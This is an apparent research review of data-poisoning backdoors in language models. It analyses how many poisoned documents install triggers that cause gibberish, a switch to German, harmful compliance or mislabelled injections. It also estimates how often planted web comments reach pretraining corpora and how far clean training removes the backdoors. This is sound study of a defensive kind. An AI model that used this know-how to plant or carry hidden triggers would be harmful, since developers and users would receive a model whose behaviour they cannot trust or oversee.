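For this series of models, the experiment rules out both a fixed percentage (b = 1) and slower growth with the square root of the corpus (b = 0.5). If the curve continued at the highest allowed value of b, a 70-billion-parameter model with 1.4 trillion training tokens would need at most about 410 documents. If the requirement were instead a fixed percentage, set by 250 documents at 13 billion parameters, the larger model would need about 1,350. Extending the curve that far is a guess, but it shows that the fixed-percentage assumption fails even allowing for uncertainty about the exact threshold.

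### Larger models came with larger corpora

A more serious problem is that model size and corpus size rise together in the main series. More clean text might make a backdoor harder to install, while a larger model might learn it from fewer examples. If the two effects were about equally strong, they would cancel, and the number of poisoned documents needed would look constant.

Suppose the threshold is proportional to Dᵃ/Nᶜ, where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters. With Chinchilla-optimal training, D is 20N, so the threshold is proportional to Nᵃ⁻ᶜ. It is therefore constant whenever a equals c, whether both are zero or both are 0.5. If both are 0.5, the 13-billion-parameter model's larger corpus would raise the threshold almost fivefold relative to the 600-million-parameter model, and its larger size would lower it by the same factor.

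The two cases predict different results for a small model trained on an unusually large corpus. If a and c are zero, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens would need the same number of poisoned documents as before, but if they are 0.5, it would need almost five times as many. The experiment did not include such a run.

The half and double corpora partly test this, because they change the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model. If a were 0.5, the largest corpus should require twice as many poisoned documents as the smallest. On Anthropic's charts, the 600-million-parameter model's perplexity began to climb after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents on all three of its corpora, and the 2-billion-parameter model's after roughly 100 to 200. There is no visible doubling, but the ranges are wide enough to allow a rise from 150 to 250, which corresponds to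 an a of about 0.37.

The design also allows a rough test of size alone, because two of the models trained on similar amounts of data. The 600-million-parameter model had 24 billion tokens in its double corpus, and the 2-billion-parameter model had 20 billion in its half corpus. The larger model seems to have learned a little sooner. This is slight evidence, from two sizes and three seeds each, but it agrees with what Bowen and colleagues found for fine-tuning.

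Neither comparison extends to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which were trained only on their standard corpora. The number of tokens per parameter may also matter in itself, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the damage random poison does to a model's predictions on clean text depends on training progress as well as model size. The safest reading of the 72 runs is that about 250 documents are enough when the corpus grows in proportion to the model and, for the smaller models, when it departs modestly from that proportion. The paper that reports these runs also varies the mixture much more widely at a fixed model size, but it does so in resumed pretraining and fine-tuning.

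### A second set of models with a different behaviour

Another pretraining experiment points to the same conclusion, although it was designed to answer a different question. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poisoned text praised one company or product over a rival, for instance one aircraft maker over another. It contained no trigger, so the behaviour was not conditional. They scored each model by the share of test items on which it gave a higher probability to the favoured side. The shift is the difference between that score and the score of a clean model of the same size.

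The poisoned share of the corpus was set as a fixed percentage, so at the same percentage a larger model saw more poisoned tokens. A larger model can therefore be compared with two versions of a smaller one, one with the same percentage of poison and one with nearly the same number of poisoned tokens. The smaller model has 65 million parameters in the first two rows and 150 million in the last two.

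| Larger model | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Observed shift | Smaller model, same rate | Smaller model, similar token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 9.5 | 18.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 4.7 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points | 16.0 | 20.1 |

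In all four rows, the token count predicts the larger model's result better than the rate does. The third row falls well short of the prediction from the count, and the scores are fairly noisy because there are only 20 test items for each of three rivalries. Still, if the rate were what mattered, the first row should have shown a shift of about 3 points instead of 11. Graf and colleagues also increased the corpus in proportion to model size, so their results can't separate the two effects either.

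### Gibberish, measured before post-training

Gibberish is probably among the easiest behaviours to install. The model only has to stop producing sensible text, without learning a new skill or choosing between kinds of answer. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced this attack, had much less success at the same poison rate when they tried to make models comply with harmful requests. Anthropic cautions that it is unclear whether the constant count holds for behaviours such as writing flawed code or bypassing safety training. If a harder behaviour needs 5,000 documents, the gibberish experiment gives no direct evidence on whether that number would also stay constant as models grow.

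The experiment also shows little about how selective the trigger was. The models wrote normally without the trigger, but Souly and colleagues tested these 72 models only with the exact trigger and with no trigger. A model that broke down after any strange string would have passed the same test. The published charts make such a general breakdown less likely, because the models trained on 100 poisoned documents didn't break down after the trigger itself, but the charts don't show how models trained on more poisoned documents responded to similar strings.

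All the measurements come from raw pretrained models, without the post-training that developers normally add. Zhang and colleagues tested a range of doses, but their results don't show whether a 13-billion-parameter model trained by 250 documents to produce gibberish would still do so after post-training. Whether measured in tokens or as a share of the corpus, that dose lies between the largest that had no clear effect in their tests and the smallest that worked. Souly and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated an attack that persists through realistic post-training.

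In the experiment on company preferences, supervised fine-tuning on clean data removed more of the effect from larger models. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. So a dose that affects models of different sizes about equally after pretraining may affect them differently after they are fine-tuned into assistants.

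### Whether attacks get easier with scale

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning attacks become easier as models grow. They argue that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant, while the attacker has more places to put them in a larger corpus.

The 72 runs support the first part within the limits already described. The second part is an assumption about how developers collect text, which the experiment didn't test. It is plausible when a developer enlarges a corpus by adding more of the open web. But a developer could also get more tokens from licensed books, from generated text, or by repeating a trusted collection, and none of these would give an outsider many new chances to insert poisoned documents. The claim that poisoning gets no harder with scale is therefore better supported than the claim that it gets easier.

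The organisations behind the experiment have described its result with different degrees of caution. The Oxford members of Souly and colleagues' team wrote that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* refers instead to every model tested, and concludes that attacks could be more feasible than people had believed. Anthropic limits the finding to its own set-up and to simple, low-stakes backdoors, and adds that nobody knows how far the trend will hold as models grow. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the largest model had 13 billion parameters and, for any one model size, the largest training corpus was at most four times the smallest.

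Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting chosen text into a particular training set, rather than the number of documents required. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. However, one long page may not be equivalent to many short ones, and some evidence suggests that poison works better when it is spread across many separate gradient steps. Access is still a real constraint, and training experiments leave it out by placing the poisoned documents directly in the corpus.

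### From a web page to a training corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated how likely it is that text planted in the comments on public web pages would end up in a corpus. They split the chance into three factors:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters).

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as raw material, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with their own text and ran a program that extracts a page's readable text, which kept the inserted comment 71.9% of the time. Among the filters used for Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus, rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that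 passed both, or 5.5% overall.

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts on randomly chosen pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million attempts, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

The true number could be higher. The first factor counts pages that display comments, even if an outsider can't post one. In the paper's breakdown by platform, only 23% of pages with comments had a form that didn't require an account. If an attacker could use only those, 250 inclusions would take more than 800,000 attempts. The estimate also leaves out moderation and spam protection, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites for ethical reasons.

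The comments were also much shorter than the poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment, averaging 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, against 1,680 tokens. Two hundred and fifty comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the amount that installed the gibberish behaviour. Matching that amount would take around 8,400 comments and more than six million attempts. Nobody knows whether the effect depends on the number of documents or the number of tokens, so the figure of 190,000 attempts should probably be read as optimistic for the attacker.

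Filters vary widely in how much faulty text they keep. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested text from a service that feeds deliberately faulty material to the crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies. Their reconstructions of three well-known filtering pipelines kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it. A code pipeline kept 93.6% of the service's faulty code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source code. The pipelines mostly reacted to a document's format and did little to check whether its content was correct. An estimate based on Dolma 3 alone could be off by a factor of ten or more in either direction for a different corpus.

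Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also provide evidence from live sites. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that serve such material or trap crawlers in endless generated pages. The researchers also looked for pages from these sites in part of FineWeb, a released pretraining corpus built from crawls up to June 2025. The crawls used for that part had captured 36 pages from one of the traps, and one of the 36 was in the corpus, which is close to the 3.0% that passed the researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. The developers of the tools run all three sites, and none of the text was designed to install a trigger, but the finding confirms that planted nonsense can reach a real training corpus at a low rate.

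Some developers now also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues rewrote pages that had already passed the filters, planted claims about companies survived in 65.3% of cases. A trigger followed by gibberish, the type of poison used in the 250-document experiment, survived in about three of 257 documents.

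## Same count, different mixtures: resumed pretraining and fine-tuning experiments

The from-scratch runs could not fully separate the effect of extra clean text from that of model size. Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that needed less compute, in which they kept the model fixed and changed only the mixture of poisoned and clean data. They resumed pretraining an existing model and fine-tuned two finished assistants. In both settings, the number of poisoned examples predicted the attack success rate (ASR) much better than their share of the data did. The number needed still depended on how densely the examples were packed into batches, when they appeared in training, and the learning rate.

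### A language switch in a half-trained model

Pythia is a family of open models whose developers released the training code, intermediate checkpoints and optimiser states along with the final weights, so other researchers can resume the original pretraining from a chosen point. Souly and colleagues used the 6.9-billion-parameter version. Its full pretraining takes 143,000 gradient steps, each on a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Most of the experiments started at step 71,000, about halfway through.

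The poison taught the model to switch from English to German after the trigger. Each poisoned sequence was ordinary text with the trigger at a random position and the next 300 tokens translated into German. This is a more specific change than gibberish, because the model has to produce fluent text in another language. It is also easier to score, because the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered outputs that switch language.

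In the main test, the model trained for 300 steps on data that was 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% poison. The researchers measured the ASR at checkpoints and plotted it against the number of poisoned sequences the model had processed. The points for the different rates overlapped. At any given count, a run with a lower rate had processed more clean text, so its points should have been lower if clean text weakened the poison.

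The fiftyfold range of rates makes this test look broader than it was, because each run had the same total length.

| Poison rate | Poisoned sequences in 300 steps | Clean sequences for each poisoned one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 307 | 999 |
| 0.5% | 1,536 | 199 |
| 1% | 3,072 | 99 |
| 5% | 15,360 | 19 |

All four rates can be compared only over the first 307 poisoned sequences. Agreement there means little if the behaviour has barely begun to appear, since curves near zero always coincide. Between 1,536 and 3,072 sequences, only the 1% and 5% runs can be compared, and after that only the 5% runs remain. The overlap is good evidence that a fivefold change in the amount of clean text hardly matters, but weaker evidence that the same is true of a fiftyfold change.

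### Densely packed batches

A poison rate of 10% can mean that every batch is 10% poisoned or that every fifth batch is 50% poisoned. Over 100 steps, both schedules contain 10,240 poisoned sequences, but the first spreads them over all 100 steps and the second over only 20. To separate these cases, Souly and colleagues varied the density of poison within a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and the frequency of poisoned batches (every step, every second step or every fifth).

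At a fixed density, the frequency of poisoned batches made little difference. The model needed about the same number of poisoned sequences whether or not clean batches came in between. Denser batches required more poisoned sequences to reach the same ASR, which led the researchers to hypothesize that the attack's success depends on the number of successive poisoned steps.

Their plots against training steps fit this idea. Denser batches needed only slightly fewer steps, so in this range the number of poisoned steps was closer to constant than the number of poisoned examples. A rough formula shows what is at stake. Suppose that the effect of S poisoned steps with k poisoned examples in each grows as

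S × kᵞ.

If γ is 1, only the total number of poisoned examples matters, and if γ is 0, only the number of training steps matters. With γ at 0.5, going from 10% to 50% density would cut the steps needed by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and raise the number of poisoned examples needed by the same factor. A slight reduction in steps suggests that γ is closer to 0 than to 1.

It is probably not exactly 0, though. In another Pythia experiment, four steps on fully poisoned batches were enough for a high ASR, whereas the gibberish behaviour in the from-scratch runs generally took more than 100 poisoned documents, nearly all in separate steps. The comparison is loose because the behaviours and training stages differ, but a fully poisoned batch seems to have more effect than a batch with one poisoned document.

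The distinction between the number of poisoned documents and the number of poisoned gradient steps hardly matters in web-scale pretraining. With batches the size of Pythia's, 250 poisoned documents would be about 23 batches apart in the 600-million-parameter model's standard corpus and about 500 apart in the 13-billion-parameter model's, so each document gets its own gradient step. In a small fine-tuning set, the two numbers can be quite different.

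### Clean text that comes before the poison

The experiment with fully poisoned batches tested whether a model becomes harder to poison after more clean pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 on ten such batches each, all at the same low learning rate. Every checkpoint had a high ASR after four batches, or 4,096 poisoned sequences, although the last had processed about 298 billion tokens of clean text and the first only 73 billion. The number of batches needed for a high ASR was also roughly the same with Pythia's original learning rates, but the results for the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

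The result suggests that long clean pretraining gives no protection in itself. It is less informative about dilution, because all the clean text in this test came before the poison and none was mixed in while the model was learning the switch.

Even after ten batches containing only poisoned examples, the model did not switch to German without the trigger. One likely reason is that the text before the trigger in each poisoned sequence was ordinary, so every poisoned example also showed the model what normal text looks like without the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat but quickly returned to almost 100% when the model resumed training on clean text. It did not fall in the runs that mixed clean and poisoned data from the start.

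### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The training sets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, up to 250 of them poisoned. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 32. The ASR rose in almost the same way for all three dataset sizes.

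To summarise the curves, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches through combinations of arithmetic operations, powers and logarithms for a simple formula that fits the data. For Llama it produced

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the ASR approaches 0.86. Solving for β gives the number needed for a chosen ASR:

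β = [ln ln n − ln ln(0.86/ASR)] / ln(1/0.86).

| Training examples | Poisoned examples for 50% ASR | Poisoned examples for 80% ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 34 |

By this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples when the training set is a hundred times larger. If success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, the 17 in the first row would rise to 1,700 in the last.

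The formula is only a convenient description of the measured range. It levels off at an ASR of 86%, although one of the Llama models reached 96%. The rule for choosing a formula required it to include the training set size, n, so the presence of n is weak evidence that size has any effect. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data or a different list of allowed operations could produce another formula.

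A repeat of the compliance experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service on sets of 900 to 50,000 examples. Set size again had little effect, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The plotted counts run to about 1,400 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 250 for Llama. OpenAI does not publish the details of the service, so the gap could come from low-rank adaptation, the learning rate or the size of the model.

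They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German, using sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three sizes, the ASR passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Most data points come from two or three runs, and most of those for the largest set come from only one, so a modest effect of size could have gone undetected. A proportional effect would have been visible, because the largest set would have needed a hundred times as many poisoned examples as the smallest.

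The formula fitted to this behaviour, ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β), implies 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the reported 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the gap, because the threshold is very sensitive to the base. Any base between 0.85 and 0.95 rounds to 0.9, and with 1,000 training examples, those limits put the 80% threshold at about 20 and 65 poisoned examples.

*The 'Sure' Trap* supports the general pattern, because the plateau it reports beyond about 50 poisoned examples depended little on the size of the training set.

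### A refusal for every poisoned example

The compliance experiments used three kinds of training example: harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful requests that contained the trigger and got a compliant answer, and harmful requests without the trigger that got a refusal. Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of the last two. If n is the size of the set and h is the number of harmless examples, then

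poisoned examples = refusals = (n − h)/2.

A set of 1,000 examples with 250 poisoned therefore had 250 refusals and 500 harmless instructions, and a set of 100,000 with the same number poisoned had 250 refusals and 99,500 harmless instructions. The poison rate fell from 25% to 0.25% of the whole set, but it stayed at 50% among harmful requests, the only prompts on which the trigger was meant to change the answer. The experiment shows that unrelated clean data hardly weakens the poison's effect. None of these runs tested 250 poisoned examples among 10,000 refusals, a mixture that a developer with a large safety dataset might have.

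The language-switching experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo fills part of the gap. Its clean examples were all English questions without the trigger, answered in English, so every one was a contrast example. There were about 900 of them in the smallest set and 99,900 in the largest, yet installing the behaviour still took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. For that behaviour, at least, adding many more contrast examples did not raise the threshold much.

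The matched refusals probably also explain much of the backdoor's selectivity. As the poison count rose, the Llama models kept refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and their near-trigger accuracy stayed high. But each increase in poison came with an equal increase in examples of the correct behaviour without the trigger. Poison alone might have weakened refusals in general, as it seems to have done in Li and colleagues' benchmark. *SilentCall* (2026), which varies the two kinds of data separately in models that use software tools, attributes selectivity to the clean data.

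Every run with poison also had matching refusals, so the false-trigger rate without them is unknown. The ASR may also have been different without them, since *Homeopathic Learning* found that adding contrast examples can raise the triggered rate. The counts in the Llama table are therefore best read as counts of pairs, so "30 poisoned examples" means 30 poisoned examples and 30 refusals.

Behaving normally also includes answering harmless requests that merely sound harmful. The model with 96% ASR refused 39% of 100 such requests, compared with 29% for a model fine-tuned without poison and 6% for the original model. With only 100 requests, the ten-point gap between the two fine-tuned models could be chance. The larger rise from the original model suggests that fine-tuning made the assistant more cautious, with or without poison.

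### Order and learning rate

Most of these runs mixed the poison evenly through the training set. Souly and colleagues also tried putting all the poisoned examples and their refusals at the beginning or the end of Llama's fine-tuning, but spreading them evenly worked best. With a constant learning rate, poison at the end was about as effective as evenly spread poison if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but 20 were not enough.

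The paper is less consistent about poison at the beginning of training. The text says 20 examples are enough there, while the plot's caption calls early poison "mostly ineffective". Both could be true if early poison leaves a weak backdoor that later clean training keeps from becoming strong, even with more poisoned examples.

The researchers were surprised that 20 poisoned examples failed when placed at the end. This implies that fine-tuning on harmless data made the behaviour harder to learn afterwards. A second comparison supports this, since fewer late poisoned examples were needed in a set of 1,000 than in a set of 10,000. The researchers have no good explanation. The result is also hard to reconcile with the Pythia experiments, where four times as much clean pretraining made no visible difference, though the models, behaviours and kinds of clean data were all different.

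Packing the poisoned examples together is probably part of why small late doses are weak. Twenty poisoned examples and 20 refusals fill little more than one batch of 32, so they can produce only two or three weight updates. If the same poison were mixed through 10,000 examples, it would reach the model in close to 20 separate updates. But early poison was packed just as closely, so packing can't explain why 20 examples worked better at the beginning than at the end.

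The number of poisoned examples needed depended more on the learning rate than on the amount of clean data. In sets of 10,000 examples, Llama needed more poisoned examples as the learning rate fell from 0.00005 to 0.000005. For GPT-3.5-turbo's language switch, a learning rate sixteen times higher reduced the number from 90 to 20, while a proportional reduction would have brought it to about 6.

Many developers lower the learning rate during training. When the rate fell steadily, poison mixed evenly through the data worked about as well as before, but poison placed at the end became ineffective because the last training steps were so small. The position of poisoned examples can therefore matter a lot even when their number is the same.

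### What further clean training did

The paper reports five tests of whether later training weakens a backdoor.

| Model and behaviour | Further training | Effect on the ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, German, three mixtures | At least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining | Slow decline, at different speeds |
| Pythia, German, five fully poisoned batches at step 142,000 | Clean pretraining to the end, about 1,000 steps | Roughly logarithmic decline |
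| Llama, harmful compliance, 20 to 1,000 poisoned examples | 100,000 harmless examples | Near zero at every dose |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, German, 90 or 180 poisoned examples | 100 or more German questions answered in English | Below 30% |
| Pythia, German | 2,000 German questions answered in English | Near zero |

The first test compared three mixtures of density and frequency, all with an ASR close to 100% when clean training began. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two. Souly and colleagues tested only these three mixtures and draw no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest. The test does show that two models with the same initial ASR can differ in how well the behaviour survives, so the dose needed for a lasting backdoor may differ from the dose needed for a high initial ASR.

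In the second test, the ASR declined logarithmically, meaning that it fell by about the same amount each time the number of clean steps grew tenfold. According to the caption, clean pretraining "does not remove the backdoor". But the poison came at the very end of pretraining, when the learning rate was at its lowest, and only about 1,000 steps remained afterwards. The backdoor may have survived partly because the model received so little further training.

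For Llama, the corresponding caption reports a fall to near zero, however many poisoned examples the model had learned from. The caption gives 32,000 steps, which looks like a mistake, since 100,000 examples in batches of 32 make about 3,100 steps and the plot ends at 3,500. The fall is the clearest case of unrelated clean data removing a backdoor, and it fits the weak results for poison at the beginning of fine-tuning.

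The last two tests used what the researchers call simulated alignment. German answers stood in for harmful ones, and the new examples taught the model to answer in English even when the question was in German. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples weakened the switch substantially, and about the same number of poisoned examples could install it. Pythia's ASR fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had general instruction training first.

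The paper draws stronger conclusions from these results in some places than in others. The introduction says that continued clean training degrades the attack "somewhat", and the discussion suggests that such training may eventually remove backdoors in certain settings. The appendix on related work makes the stronger claim that the pretraining attacks "do not persist through post-training", but the discussion explains that the experiments did not assess realistic post-training.

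The narrower statement is better supported. The simulated alignment data directly discouraged the planted behaviour, and a model could fit it by never writing German, with or without the trigger. Ordinary safety training has a similar effect on harmful compliance because it teaches refusals, but a developer who didn't know about a more unusual behaviour would have no reason to train against it. Some backdoors survive clean post-training, including the one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that became measurable only after supervised fine-tuning.

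## Weak and reliable installation: small adapter experiments and a comparison of models from 1 to 70 billion parameters

A model responds to the trigger unreliably when the dose of poison is large enough to have an effect but too small to work every time. Lelle's experiments with LoRA adapters cover this range in the most detail. They mainly use a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's family of open models.

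Lelle added the poisoned examples to a set of 546 prompts labelled as benign or as injections, without removing any, so every model trained on the same clean data. Each poisoned example was a copy of a randomly chosen injection, with the trigger in front and the label changed to benign. The original injection stayed in the set with its correct label, so every poisoned example had its own contrast example.

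Lelle's thresholds come from 30 models, three at each count from 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The backdoor was detectable at 15 examples, worked about half the time at 19, and worked more than 90% of the time at 23.

The false-trigger rate hardly changed over this range. Without the trigger, the models missed between 4% and 9% of injections on average, compared with 8% for a model trained without poison. The models trained on 15 poisoned examples were therefore weakly poisoned but no less selective than the reliably poisoned ones, at least on ordinary prompts.

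The unpoisoned model missed five of the 60 test injections without the trigger and one with it. The trigger may have made the model slightly more likely to flag a prompt, or the difference may be chance. Either way, the fairest baseline for a poisoned model's ASR is the unpoisoned model's miss rate with the trigger, about 2%.

### Why the middle of the curve varies most

The standard deviation between runs was 7 to 9 points at 15 to 17 examples. It rose to 14–22 points for most counts from 18 to 22, then fell to 2–6 points at 23 and 24.

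Much of this pattern could come from the shape of the curve. Suppose that every run follows the same S-shaped curve f, but that chance moves it slightly to the left or right. With k poisoned examples, run s then has an ASR of f(k − tₛ), where tₛ is that run's shift. If the shifts of two runs differ by a small amount δ, their ASRs differ by about

f′ × δ,

where f′ is the slope of the curve. The difference is hard to see where the curve is flat and large where it is steep. Between 17 and 23 examples, the average ASR rose by 52 points, or about 9 points per example. A standard deviation of 14 to 22 points therefore corresponds to shifts of about two examples. The seed may have changed the required dose by only a tenth, but that was enough to separate a mostly working backdoor from a mostly failing one.

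### Half the prompts or half the models

An average ASR of 50% can mean that every model shows the behaviour on half of the triggered prompts, or that half of the models show it on all of them and the rest on none. The standard deviation between models distinguishes the two cases, because it is close to zero in the first and 50 points in the second. In general, when every model has an ASR of either 0% or 100% and the average is m, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)).

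Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter models were close to the first case. At 19 poisoned examples, the average ASR was 56.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. With only three runs, a spread that small means they were all between about 48% and 64%. Even at 22 examples, where the runs differed most, the reported figures imply that no run can have been below 38%. The rank-8 adapters also clearly fit the first case. With 25 poisoned examples, their three runs had ASRs between 52% and 55%.

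"Half the time" here means on half of the prompts. Lelle's test always took the most probable answer, so repeating a prompt would give the same label again. One plausible explanation is that the trigger adds a push towards the benign label, while injections differ in how strongly the model would otherwise flag them. If m(x) is the model's preference for the injection label on prompt x and s is the strength of the push, then

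ASR = P(m(x) < s).

A moderate push may change the label only on the less obvious injections. This is a conjecture, since Lelle did not measure these preferences, but it would explain why the ASR rises gradually with the poison count.

It could also explain one of Lelle's findings differently. At 20 examples, the exact trigger worked on 53% of prompts and citations of other documents in the same series worked on 26%. At 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the model first memorises the exact citation and later learns a broader cue. But if the other citations always had, say, 80% of the exact trigger's push towards the behaviour, their success rate would also lag in the middle of the curve and catch up near the top, without any change in what the model had learned.

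The runs differed much more for Llama 3.2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from another family. Lelle trained it three times with 25 poisoned examples. One run reached 27% to 30%, another 72% to 90% and the third 88% to 97%, depending on the evaluation. The average of 71% does not show how much weaker one run was than the other two. Even that run was far above the unpoisoned models' 1%, so none of the three failed completely. The individual figures are also uncertain. Lelle attributes the differences between evaluations to one to three test prompts, but the gap between 72% and 90% is eleven prompts out of 60.

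*TARE* (2026), a study of backdoor defences, also reports partial success at a low dose. In three runs of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, 50 poisoned documents gave ASRs of 79%, 79% and 60%, while 250 gave 100% every time.

In principle, training runs could also split into complete successes and complete failures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that models trained with different seeds can fall into separate groups near the scale at which an ordinary ability first appears. The average score can then rise smoothly even though few individual models score near it. The experimenters trained 80 models on each data mixture to look for such groups. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities can appear abruptly within a single training run, at a time that depends on chance.

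Three runs per dose are too few to reliably detect a split between complete success and complete failure. If each run were equally likely to end either way, all three would have the same outcome one time in four.

### The same doses in a model with 7 billion parameters

Lelle repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, keeping the data, trigger, number of training steps and adapter rank the same. The larger model learned the behaviour from fewer examples.

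| Poisoned examples | Average ASR, 1.5 billion | Average ASR, 7 billion | Lowest and highest run, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% (one run) | 6.1% | 1.7% and 11.7% |
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 25.6% | 3.3% and 58.3% |
| 7 | | 66.1% | 58.3% and 78.3% |
| 10 | 1.7% (one run) | 85.0% | 75.0% and 98.3% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 96.1% | 91.7% and 100% |

At 15 examples, the behaviour was already reliable in the larger model but only just detectable in the smaller one. Runs again varied most on the steep part of the curve, which for the larger model was around five examples. Lelle's summary gives an ASR of 58% at five examples, but that is the best of three runs, which averaged 26%. The paper also puts the middle of the transition below a poison rate of 1%, but based on the averages it is at about six examples, or 1.1%.

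The size of the advantage depends on the ASR chosen. To reach an average above 90%, the smaller model needed 23 examples and the larger one needed 11 to 15, fewer by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. To reach an average above 50%, the smaller model needed 19 and the larger one six or seven, fewer by a factor of about three. If the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/Nᶜ, where N is the number of parameters, then c is between 0.28 and 0.48 for the 90% level and between 0.65 and 0.75 for the 50% level.

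Souly and colleagues could have missed an effect of this kind in their pretraining runs, because their larger models also had more clean text. Here the clean data stayed the same. But these estimates of c come from one pair of models, so they are weak evidence about other model families, pretraining or much larger models.

The comparison also changes the size of the adapter, because an adapter of a given rank has more trainable parameters when the matrices it modifies are larger. The 7-billion-parameter model's layers are 2.3 times as wide as the smaller model's, so its adapter is roughly twice as large. Adapter size can have a large effect on ASR. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 25 poisoned examples gave an average ASR of 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, though the result at rank 16 came from a single run. *Poison with Style* (2026) also found that ASR rose with rank, over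 ranks from 4 to 32, when it trained a code-writing model to produce insecure code. Lelle's larger model may therefore have needed fewer examples partly because it had a larger adapter.

The same learning rate may also suit one model better than the other. Even so, the result is good evidence that this larger model, trained this way, was easier to poison. It matches the trend that Wan and colleagues reported in 2023, and the experiment compared the models on the same clean data at several doses. Testing whether size itself is the reason would require more model sizes, with the adapter and learning rate varied separately.

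### Four behaviours in six models

A wider comparison gives a much less orderly picture. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a benchmark of about 800 poisoned models from six open assistants with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the models to do one of four things when the trigger was present:

- comply with harmful requests;
- label harmful prompts as safe;
- answer ordinary questions in a very negative tone;
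- write negatively about one famous person, whose appearance in the conversation was itself the trigger.

The training sets combined poisoned examples, contrast examples and ordinary instructions, and started from 100, 250 or 500 harmful instructions. Most models were trained at a poison rate of 10%, and the rest at 1% or 5%.

Those last three numbers are not poison counts. A training set with C clean examples and a poison rate of ρ has ρC/(1 − ρ) poisoned examples. If the set had 500 ordinary instructions and 100 to 500 contrast examples, a 10% rate would mean about 67 to 111 poisoned examples, and a 1% rate about 6 to 10. These counts are approximate because the paper describes the mixture in two ways. Its main text implies that all 994 available contrast examples stayed in the set, in which case a 10% rate would mean 166 poisoned examples.

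The table below gives the ASR followed by the false-trigger rate for the strongest backdoor of each kind.

| Behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38% / 11% | 22% / 13% | 64% / 1% | 82% / 23% | 79% / 45% | 40% / 0% |
| Labelling harmful prompts safe | 100% / 13% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 14% | 15% / 1% | 70% / 0% | 96% / 8% |
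| Negative tone | 83% / 2% | 85% / 1% | 5% / 2% | 71% / 1% | 75% / 3% | 8% / 1% |
| Hostility to one person | 95% / 0% | 63% / 0% | 92% / 3% | 97% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The false-trigger rates in the last row may understate how often the model was hostile without the trigger, because the judge counted only negative statements about the chosen person, and the untriggered prompts did not mention him. A model that had become hostile to everyone could still have scored 0%.

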